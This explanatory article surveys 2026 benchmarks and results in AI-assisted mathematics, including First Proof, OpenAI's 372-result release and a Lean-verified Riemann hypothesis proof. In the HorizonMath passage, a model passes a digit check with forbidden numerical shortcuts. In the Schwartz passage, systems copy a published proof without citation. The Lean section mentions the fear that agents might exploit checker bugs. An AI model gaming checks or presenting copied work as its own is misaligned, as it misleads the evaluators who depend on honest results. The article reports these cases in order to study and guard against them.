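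The repository for the earlier version of *HorizonMath*, by Wang, Motwani and colleagues, divides the 101 problems by how answers are checked. For 59 problems, the verifier compares digits. In another 33, the model must beat a published record, and in the remaining nine it must produce a new object.

The task in one of the digit problems is to find a formula for an integral from a physics calculation, equal to about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and the benchmark requires 20. A wrong formula would be very unlikely to match so closely by accident, but the match doesn't prove the formula is correct, and for this answer Wang and colleagues also give a derivation.

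A model can get every digit right without finding a formula, by having the computer evaluate the integral numerically, so a language model also checks each answer for forbidden operations. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, produced 50 answers that passed the numerical test but used forbidden operations. It solved ten problems legitimately, so comparing digits alone would have made its score about six times as high.

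The best score is 13 of 113 (11.5 per cent), by GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting. Seven of the 13 were calibration problems, so it solved six of the 103 open ones, or about 6 per cent. Experts have checked all six solutions. One is a modest improvement to a bound on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number for k is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party includes k people who all know one another or k who are all strangers. The upper bound for large k fell from roughly 3.80^k to 3.73^k. GPT-5.4 Pro first found this improvement by tuning functions within a method that mathematicians had already developed.

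Even an exact match can be worthless if the problem asks for an explanation. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) describes qtBench, a set of 29 open problems that ask why certain numbers arise. In a simplified example, a 3 × 3 grid has five staircase-shaped paths that never go below the diagonal, and theory predicts that their values are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Counting the whole squares between each path and the diagonal gives these values and explains the pattern. Assigning the same five numbers to the paths in any order also passes the numerical check but explains nothing. Cainelli and colleagues found no formal rule that separates natural answers from arbitrary ones, so they use a language model as a first judge and leave the final decision to a mathematician.

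### First Proof's referees

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) tests written proofs, which these programs cannot grade. Abouzaid and colleagues argued that a good test question is one that a mathematician met in research and solved but has not yet posted online. In February 2026 they published ten such questions with encrypted solutions, and they released the solutions about a week later. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger works, with proofs of roughly five pages or less.

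This round of First Proof was an experiment with no formal grading and no control over human help. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that models produced confident proofs of all ten statements in the team's own tests, but only two were correct, and one of those was nearly identical to an existing proof. OpenAI thought six of its ten answers were probably right, but its models had worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians. Others soon found possible holes in at least one of the six.

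In the June round, the organisers ran every system themselves, which removed the doubt about human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gave four systems ten new problems whose human proofs were unpublished and at most eight pages long. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt per problem. Two or three referees then read each of the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without a second review.

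Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. The best system was ProofCouncil, built by a team mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It calls several models, chiefly GPT-5.5 Pro. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports six or seven passes for ProofCouncil and four or five for GPT-5.5 Pro alone. The counts are ranges because some answers were borderline.

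Computing costs varied far more than results. GPT-5.5 Pro cost between $8 and $16 per problem, and ProofCouncil between $36 and $951. The $951 was for a geometry problem from Larry Guth on which no system made substantial progress. The UCLA team's system, also built on GPT-5.5 Pro, cost between $189 and $757 per problem. A Princeton system built on Gemini cost an estimated $61 to $198.

Thirty experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the submissions. That is about 60 working days, or a day and a half per submission, not counting the time spent writing the problems and checking the human solutions. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI proof is "kind of a painful, thankless task". The AI proofs were often detailed on routine steps but brief on the hardest ones, where a referee most needs help.

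### What the referees could see

Because people had already solved the problems, the contributors could record in advance how hard each one had been. Guth estimated that his problem had taken about two weeks at a third of his working time, and every system failed on it. A problem about random processes had taken three specialists four to five weeks, yet one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. In these two cases, human effort was a poor guide to how hard a problem was for AI.

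Richard Schwartz's problem shows that an unpublished answer does not rule out contamination. A Möbius band is a strip joined into a loop with a half-twist. In 2025 Schwartz published a proof that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band that does not pass through itself. For First Proof he set a version with different mathematical assumptions, so that the systems could not simply cite his theorem. He wrote beforehand that somebody who did not know his solution might need years. Three systems passed, all by translating his published argument to the new version. Two reproduced it down to the diagram labels without citing his paper, which would probably count as plagiarism if a human author did it.

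Referees can also give credit for an answer that nobody expected. One problem asked for which probabilities p an inequality about weighted coin tosses holds. The contributors had proved it for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values that appeared to be new, but did not cover the contributors' whole range. All three referees passed it, whereas a program comparing it with the contributors' answer would have rejected it.

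The drawback of this flexibility is that referees can disagree. To build a test for automatic graders, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) dropped one error-prone system and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which were 16 of the remaining 29 (13 flawed and three correct). Some disagreements didn't affect the result. For example, one referee called ProofCouncil's answer to the first problem essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions, but both ratings are passes. Still, the referees' grades are clearly less certain than the check on a Hadamard matrix.

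### The October round

The third round, in October, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and introduced negative marks for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems and that Astra on its own solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

| System | Round | Problems passed | Computing cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
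| ProofCouncil | June | 7 of 10 | $3,186 | $455 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | June | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| ProofCouncil | October | 9 of 10 | $1,888 | $210 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 7 of 10 | $36 | $5 |

These scores do not show a reliable trend. Jiang and colleagues, nine of whom worked on the UCLA system in the June round, warn against pooling the two rounds because the problems and the marking rules changed. With ten problems per round, a rise from five to seven could easily be luck. The fall in cost is much larger, but it also depends on which problems the organisers chose.

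The new marking rules favor leaving a problem blank over submitting a wrong proof. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.5 to pass. Anthropic's entry, Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing for five problems and solved three of the other five. MerLean solved four. Humanize, built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors. For a working mathematician, a system that leaves hard problems blank may be more useful than one that scores slightly higher but mixes correct proofs with convincing wrong ones.

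A pass in First Proof adds less to mathematics than a solved open problem, because the contributor already has a proof. The exceptions are passes that contain a new argument, such as the one about random processes. But the organisers chose problems that arose in ordinary research, so the results are better evidence of whether AI could help with a mathematician's daily work.

### Tests with known answers

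FrontierMath Tiers 1–4, an earlier Epoch AI benchmark that OpenAI funded, has several hundred problems that take specialists hours to days to solve. Abouzaid and colleagues explain that every answer is a whole number or a symbolic expression, so a program can grade it. When Glazer, Erdil and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* (2024), no model solved more than 2 per cent of the problems. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved about 40 per cent of those in the first three tiers.

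Humanity's Last Exam covers many subjects besides mathematics. Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) and reported a best score of 8 per cent on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The exam's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on it in October, according to Artificial Analysis in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

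These tests show progress well because they have many questions, cost little to mark and give partial scores long before a model can solve an open problem. Much of the rise in scores must reflect better models, but access to tools also helps, so scores with and without tools are not directly comparable.

A high score does not show how the model reached its answers. It may have found the right number from a pattern in small cases without being able to prove that the pattern continues. Contamination is also harder to exclude. Nearly all the FrontierMath problems are private, but OpenAI has access to some of them and their solutions. A high score also does not guarantee success at writing proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on the refined exam in the same month that the Siege system, which is built on that model, solved three of First Proof's ten problems. The two scores are not on the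 same scale, because the exam covers other subjects and gives no negative marks. Even so, a reader who knew only the exam score would probably have expected Siege to solve more.

The three kinds of test have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is better evidence of ability than a high score on any one.

| | Program-checked open problems | Refereed, unpublished problems | Known-answer tests |
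|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | No known answer to copy, though the method may be in print | Answer unpublished, but a close relative may be in print | Depends on keeping questions and answers private |
| Certainty of the grade | Very high for an explicit object, lower for matching digits or sample cases | Moderate, since referees often disagree | High for the final answer, none for the reasoning |
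| Known difficulty | Rough estimates, and some problems may be impossible | Contributors record how hard their own proofs were | Experts have already solved each question |
| Cost | A verifier for each problem, then almost nothing per check | About a day and a half of expert time per submission in June | Questions are expensive to write but cheap to mark |
| Range of mathematics | Mainly constructions and counterexamples | Most fields, if the proof is short | Questions with a short, definite answer |
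| Value of a success in itself | A new result, though sometimes a minor one | Usually small, unless the argument is new | None |

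## OpenAI's release of 372 results: when proofs arrive faster than people can read them

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in 722 manuscripts, on subjects from number theory to mathematical physics. In June, First Proof's referees had needed about a day and a half of expert time for each short proof. At that rate, one expert would need about five years to referee all 722 manuscripts, and some of them are far longer than anything in First Proof.

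### What OpenAI published

The results came from the unreleased model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), that proof took about 10,000 AI agents, but most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI puts the average effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this costs between $100 and $1,000.

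OpenAI put the manuscripts in a public repository after consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The repository has rules for revising and citing the papers, Lean proofs for many of them, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

Press reports gave different totals, partly because they counted different things. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports "more than 350" findings, and Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge, reports "nearly 400". Both are roundings of 372. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts manuscripts instead, and Signal Desk's figure of 719 excludes the three that OpenAI withdrew. There are about twice as many manuscripts as results because OpenAI groups related papers together.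 *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 papers in 40 groups for theoretical computer science.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems the model attempted |
| 372 | Problems on which OpenAI published a result |
| About 234 | Problems solved in full (63% of the 372) |
| About 100 | Problems solved in special cases (27%) |
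| 722, later 719 | Manuscripts |
| 300 | Manuscripts whose main result had a Lean proof (42% of the 719) |

The last figure is a share of manuscripts, so it doesn't give the share of the 372 problems that have a machine-checked solution. OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Many of the problems were important. They include 90 of the 500 that AI models had ranked as the top open problems in mathematics. Xiaolei Wu, a mathematician who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found almost all the major open problems of his field in the section on group theory. Only 78 of the 372 results (21 per cent) are counterexamples, so most of the release does not fit Gowers's suggestion that a computer could reach the unit distance counterexample by trying many things.

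### A success rate of 9 per cent

The 372 results came from 4,000 attempts, a success rate of about 9 per cent, or about 6 per cent counting only the problems solved in full. With this many attempts, luck has little effect on either rate, but the choice of problems could have a large effect. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9 per cent with a rate of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog, repeats a rumour that the company tried about 500 problems to get its ten August results, which would be a rate of 2 per cent. Nobody can tell from these rates whether the model improved without knowing how hard each set of problems was.

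OpenAI still disclosed much more than it did when it announced the unit distance result. Outsiders can now calculate an overall failure rate, have an estimate of the computing cost, and know that mathematicians did not guide the model through most of the proofs.

OpenAI did not explain how it chose the 4,000 problems, as the mathematician Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts. Mathematicians could learn more about the model's weaknesses from a list of the roughly 3,600 failures, sorted by subject, than from the total. OpenAI included prompts only for the ten results with reasoning summaries. Since the model is unreleased, nobody else can repeat the attempts or test a rival model on the same problems.

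The cost estimate also covers only the successes. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Failed attempts could have cost more than successful ones, because a model that finds a proof can stop early. At least one result was also an expensive exception to the average, since OpenAI says its result on the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure.

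### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of one wrong sign. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October the company had also repaired 14 other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level.

Together, these are about 2 per cent of the manuscripts. The true error rate among the unformalized papers could be much higher, because four days was too short for anyone to read most of them.

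The three withdrawals also show how an error can spread when new papers depend on one another. The release's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions depends on other new papers too. The problem is whether some algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The model's 62-page proof that no such algorithm exists uses two other new results from the release, so anyone who wants to check the answer by reading it has to read three papers.

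### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the most important results for computer scientists was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The result comes with a Lean proof. A unique game is a puzzle in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other.

Suppose x, y and z can each be 0, 1 or 2, and counting wraps around, so 2 + 1 = 0. The rules y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 1 can all hold at once, for instance with x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2. If the last rule is x = z + 2 instead, at most two of the three can hold at once.

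Checking whether all the rules can hold is easy, because choosing a value for one variable fixes the variables linked to it. The task is much harder when some rules have to fail. Under the theorem, if the number of possible values is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold together from those in which almost none can. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this task would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose answers a computer can quickly check, so P would equal NP.

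This sets a limit on what many other algorithms can guarantee. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast algorithm that always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links. If P does not equal NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher share. The release also contains a direct proof of this limit that doesn't use unique games, and a similar proof for the problem of choosing the fewest points that touch every link.

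The result lets algorithm designers stop searching for better guarantees on these problems. It does not make any existing program faster. Software can still do better than 87.8 per cent on real networks, because the limit applies to the worst case.

### Prime numbers and matrix multiplication

The proof of a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" surprised number theorists most. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the important zeros of the zeta function on the centre line of a strip that runs from 0 to 1. Before October, nobody had excluded zeros from any part of the strip except a sliver that gets ever narrower. The model's 199-page proof shows that there are none beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8. The standard estimate for the number of primes below x is therefore wrong by at most about x^(7/8). For example, there are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80, and the error is at most about 10^70,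 ignoring smaller factors.

Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" for the result, according to a New York Times article that The Straits Times republished. But Leech and colleagues see no practical use for it. The result removes the need for random choices in some algorithms, such as a common test for whether a number is prime, but the random versions are already fast.

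Matrix multiplication is closer to everyday computing. The usual method for multiplying two square tables with n rows takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that about n^2.81 are enough, and researchers later reduced the exponent to about 2.37. The October release lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November OpenAI proved that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent. Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many computer scientists had been confident the answer was 2. He had not expected a proof of any limit above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

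The exponent ignores constant factors, which decide whether a method is useful at ordinary sizes. For tables with 10,000 rows, n³ is a thousand times larger than n^(9/4), so the usual method is still faster if the new method's constant factor is more than a thousand times larger. The algorithms behind earlier record exponents have such large constants that nobody uses them. Programmers would benefit from the October result only if someone found a version with much smaller constants.

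### Tao's five stages

Tao had described the problem of too many proofs before the October release, in his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. The written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, starts from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. Tao finds something missing from that goal and from each of the next three versions, and ends with five stages:

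1. **Solve the problem.** Pursuing this alone produces many wrong proofs, such as those of the Riemann hypothesis that strangers email to mathematicians.
2. **Verify the solution.** A proof can be correct and still be one that nobody understands, including the person who prompted the model.
3. **Communicate it clearly.** AI-written proofs often spend pages on trivial steps and hurry through the new ones.
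4. **Get other mathematicians to digest and accept it.** They have to work the result into their own research, and Tao thinks authors and their tools can encourage this but not control it.
5. **Build it into the theory of the field.** Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, connect it to its neighbours and teach it from textbooks, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

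In the past, success at one stage usually brought success at the others. Solving a hard problem often required a new technique, which other researchers then took up, students learned, and somebody eventually explained in a textbook. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable proxy for overall progress.

Tao expects this link to break when people optimise heavily for the number of solutions, since a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. He thinks AI makes this likely for two reasons. Generative models are designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, so they are good at meeting a measure without achieving what it is supposed to track. AI companies also have a financial incentive to pursue achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote. The result would be "proof abundance", in which proofs pile up faster than people can verify them, write them up readably,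 referee them or turn them into theory.

He also claims that many applications become feasible only after mathematicians have fully digested the underlying theory. He gives no example, but he points out that AI models learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries reworking. Roman Sauer's experience with the October release fits this. Sauer had a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behaviour. He told Proofs and Prompts that this trick, and two papers that developed it, appear in the model's solutions to two unrelated problems.

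### How far the October results got

The release largely fits Tao's prediction. The model took the equivalent of three hours per result on average, but fewer than half of the manuscripts had a Lean proof. Even with a Lean proof, people still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem, and according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that any of them matched by 10 October. This comparison need not take long. For example, the statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

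Communication was worse. Wilton thought the write-ups varied wildly in quality, and expected to need months to go through the dozen or so results he cared about. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, read the model's proof on the night of the release. In messages to Aaronson, which he published in *Shtetl-Optimized*, she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining how its methods could get around known impossibility results.

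Tao argues that some difficulty in reading is useful. In a paper written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the hard part is. He learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers. The difficulty Moshkovitz complained about did not point her to the important steps, because the essential claims about one part of the construction were scattered over the whole paper.

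Wilton objected that OpenAI named no authors and did not submit the papers to journals, which normally find referees. Tao's rule is that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By that rule, most of the 372 results were not ready to publish, even those with Lean proofs. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs.

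Tao's list of goals also includes training the next generation. Graduate students and young researchers would have to do much of the reading, but Henry Bradford worried in Proofs and Prompts that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend years learning mathematics. If he is right, fewer people will be able to explain the proofs as their number grows.

### Using a theorem before anyone understands its proof

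Someone could reply to Tao that a large stock of true statements is useful straight away, and the Unique Games proof supports this. Computer scientists had spent more than 20 years working out what would follow if the conjecture were true, and all of those consequences became theorems as soon as a correct proof existed, whether or not anyone understood it. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis similarly made many conditional theorems unconditional, and four other papers in the release cite it.

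In both examples, mathematicians had already built theories around the conjectures, so a bare "yes" was useful. Most new statements do not have decades of such work behind them, and a false one can do damage if others build on it, as the wrong sign did. The argument is therefore strongest for famous conjectures with Lean proofs.

A new method is harder than a theorem to use without understanding it. Moshkovitz reported that the Unique Games proof uses a strange new code, built recursively and quite unlike the codes researchers in the area normally use. Moshkovitz still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. Other researchers can cite the theorem now, but they need to know why this code works before they can adapt it to a different problem. Similarly, someone trying to reduce the constant factors in the matrix multiplication algorithm would have to understand the algorithm.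 Tao's claim about applications therefore fits the methods in the release better than its theorems.

### AI as the reader

The other reply is that AI will also read and explain the proofs. Moshkovitz's experience gives this some support. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the Unique Games proof was supposed to guarantee, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper. Xie used Claude for the first reading in a survey of the release. OpenAI has promised better citations and explanations in future releases.

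Tao expects AI to get much better at exposition. He is more doubtful about the last two stages, because acceptance means that other mathematicians take up an idea, and an AI explanation can make that easier but can't do it for them. He also worries that a proof can become so polished that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

The disagreement partly depends on who needs to understand the result. Nicholas Williams wrote in Proofs and Prompts that "the end goal must always be human understanding", and for that purpose AI can shorten people's work but not replace it. An application might not need human understanding. If an AI system could take a theorem, find a use for it and build a working product, Tao's last two stages would matter much less for practical value. In the papers that cite the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the model builds on its own results within mathematics, but the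 release has led to nothing comparable outside mathematics. The November result on matrix multiplication is weaker evidence, because a lower limit does not need the method that achieves it, although the number 9/4 gave the model a target.

### What people have read and corrected since

Specialists turned to the most famous results first. Two days after the release, Calegari posted a short digest of some of the number theory. He wrote that nobody had imagined proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis without the full hypothesis. Somebody outside OpenAI reran the Lean check, and a follow-up paper appeared the same month. The quasi-Riemann result also rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had weakened many theorems about primes. On 19 October Tao published a sketch of the proof that they do not exist, and the next day he set up an experimental challenge to explore its arguments. Xie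 extended one of the new lemmas about logical circuits, as described earlier.

Work on the rest of the release has relied on volunteers. On 24 October, in *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited everyone from students to professors to help rewrite the papers. They said the original papers could be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. They were still looking for reviewers for the revisions in each subject. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences on major AI results, which would pay for some of the work that Tao thinks the profession undervalues.

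In November, people were still working through the proof of the quasi-Riemann result when the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded part of it. That same month, an AI system proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he could no longer cover every major result on his blog, but made an exception for this one because it had his name on it.

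## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that nobody can yet explain

In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI model Claude. He published the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no explanatory paper. By the next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library were fully confident that the proof was correct. Two weeks later, mathematicians were still trying to understand it.

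### How evenly the primes are spread

Primes get rarer as numbers grow. A number near n has about a 1 in log n chance of being prime, and adding up these chances gives the standard estimate of how many primes lie below any x. For a million, the estimate is about 78,630 and the true number is 78,498, an error of about 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that for every x above 2,657 the error is less than √x × log x/(8π), which is 550 for a million. The number of heads in a long series of coin tosses also differs from half by roughly the square root of the number of tosses, so the hypothesis implies that primes are spread about as evenly as chance would spread them.

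Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when s is greater than 1 and extends to complex numbers. He found a formula that starts from an estimate of the number of primes up to x and adds a wave for each nontrivial zero of this function. A zero with real part 0.7 would produce errors of about x^0.7 in the estimate. Under the hypothesis, all these zeros have real part 1/2, so no wave grows faster than about √x. Researchers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros without finding an exception, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026).

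OpenAI's October result had limited the error for primes below 10^80 to about 10^70. The full hypothesis brings it below 10^41.

The generalised hypothesis is about primes in sequences with a fixed step. With a step of 4, for example, every odd prime is in either 1, 5, 9, 13, … or 3, 7, 11, 15, …. Below a million, the first sequence contains 39,175 primes and the second contains 39,322. The function 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …, one of the Dirichlet L-functions, governs the difference between the two counts. Each step size has its own set of these functions. Alpöge also proved that the important zeros of all Dirichlet L-functions have real part 1/2, so primes divide almost equally among the sequences that can contain many of them.

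### Seventeen million lines of Lean

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the release found 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The files had almost no comments. Claude had also drafted a version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it was too unreadable to publish. That length surprised Bloom more than the claim did.

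The argument has a fairly simple outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate concerns weighted sums over the primes up to x, minus their expected values. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the centre line, such a sum would repeatedly rise far above √x. The proof shows that, over some long stretches of numbers, a combination of these sums never rises much above √x. Standard analysis then excludes zeros to the right of the line, and a symmetry of the zeta function excludes those to the left.

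The estimate is the difficult part. Alpöge traces his approach to Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method counts how many times a polynomial vanishes at each point. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes three times at each zero, it has at most four distinct zeros. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing three times.

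Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using a chain of theta lifts to imitate these repeats. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. The chain has about √x links for the primes up to x, so about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge had also recognised a simpler form of Stepanov's method in an argument from OpenAI's October release, so at least one idea in that release was useful to a specialist within weeks.

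### What the checkers established and what people had to read

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had read and vetted the definition in Mathlib |
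| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

Using several checkers reduces the risk that a bug in one lets a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent attempt this unless asked to. He had just written con-leche, one of two checkers that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche accepted the proof's 1.47 million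 declarations in just over three minutes. An older version gave no verdict because it did not support a construction used in the proof.

To confirm that the formal statements meant what was intended, people had to read about twenty lines of Lean, including four statements besides Mathlib's own. Mathlib's version states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit Claude's proof.

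The exception for s = 1 shows why people need to read such statements closely. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version did not exclude s = 1, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed this out. The exception makes no difference, because Mathlib's value is not 0. If it had been 0, the version without the exception would have counted 1 as a zero with the wrong real part, and would have been false even though the Riemann hypothesis is true.

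The statements about Dirichlet L-functions were part of Alpöge's release, so people could not rely on earlier vetting. Some of these functions have zeros on the edge of the strip, where the real part is 0. The release correctly excludes them by requiring the real part to be greater than 0. If it had required "at least 0", the statement would have been false. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) links to an explanation of why all five theorems have the intended meaning, and to his own run of the checks.

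### Masullo's draft

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a very different proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Vakil had planned to wait another year before making it public. About eight hours later, he added that several people had reported finding problems in the draft with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

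Masullo's draft is not an accepted proof, though the reported problems do not show that his approach is hopeless. Even if he repairs it, the theorem will no longer be new. A proof by a different method could still be valuable if readers could follow its ideas.

### Theorems that no longer need an assumption

Mathematicians have published many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, puts the number in the hundreds, and Maier refers to thousands. The theorems that assume only what Alpöge proved now hold without that condition.

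One example goes back to Leonhard Euler, who listed 65 "convenient" numbers, the largest of which is 1,848. None of them can be written as ab + bc + ca, where a, b and c are different positive whole numbers. The number 11 is not on the list, because 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 11. Mathematicians already knew that the list was complete if the generalised hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. It does hold for them, so the list is complete.

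People can combine the new proof with other formalized results without understanding it. Maier reports that volunteers used it with an existing formalization to obtain a machine-checked proof of Robin's inequality, which limits the sum of a number's divisors. Guy Robin showed in 1984 that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

But "generalised Riemann hypothesis" often refers to a larger class of functions, and theorems that assume it for that class are still conditional. For example, in 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that for infinitely many primes p, the decimal expansion of 1/p has the longest possible repeating cycle, p − 1 digits, as 1/7 does with its cycle of six. His proof assumes the hypothesis for functions that Alpöge's theorems don't cover. Anyone who wants to remove the condition from an old theorem therefore has to check which functions its proof uses.

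The proof also changed few mathematicians' expectations. Yates writes that everyone believed the hypothesis, so most researchers already expected its consequences to be true. They can now state those consequences as theorems.

### A test for prime numbers

The generalised hypothesis has a well-known consequence for how computers test whether a number is prime. To test 561, a computer subtracts 1 and halves the result until it is odd, which gives 35. It then raises 2 to the power 35 and squares repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by 561 each time. The remainders are 263, 166, 67 and 1. With a prime, the only remainders whose square leaves 1 are 1 and the prime minus 1. The square of 67 also leaves 1, so 561 is not prime. The test shows this without finding the factors, 3, 11 and 17.

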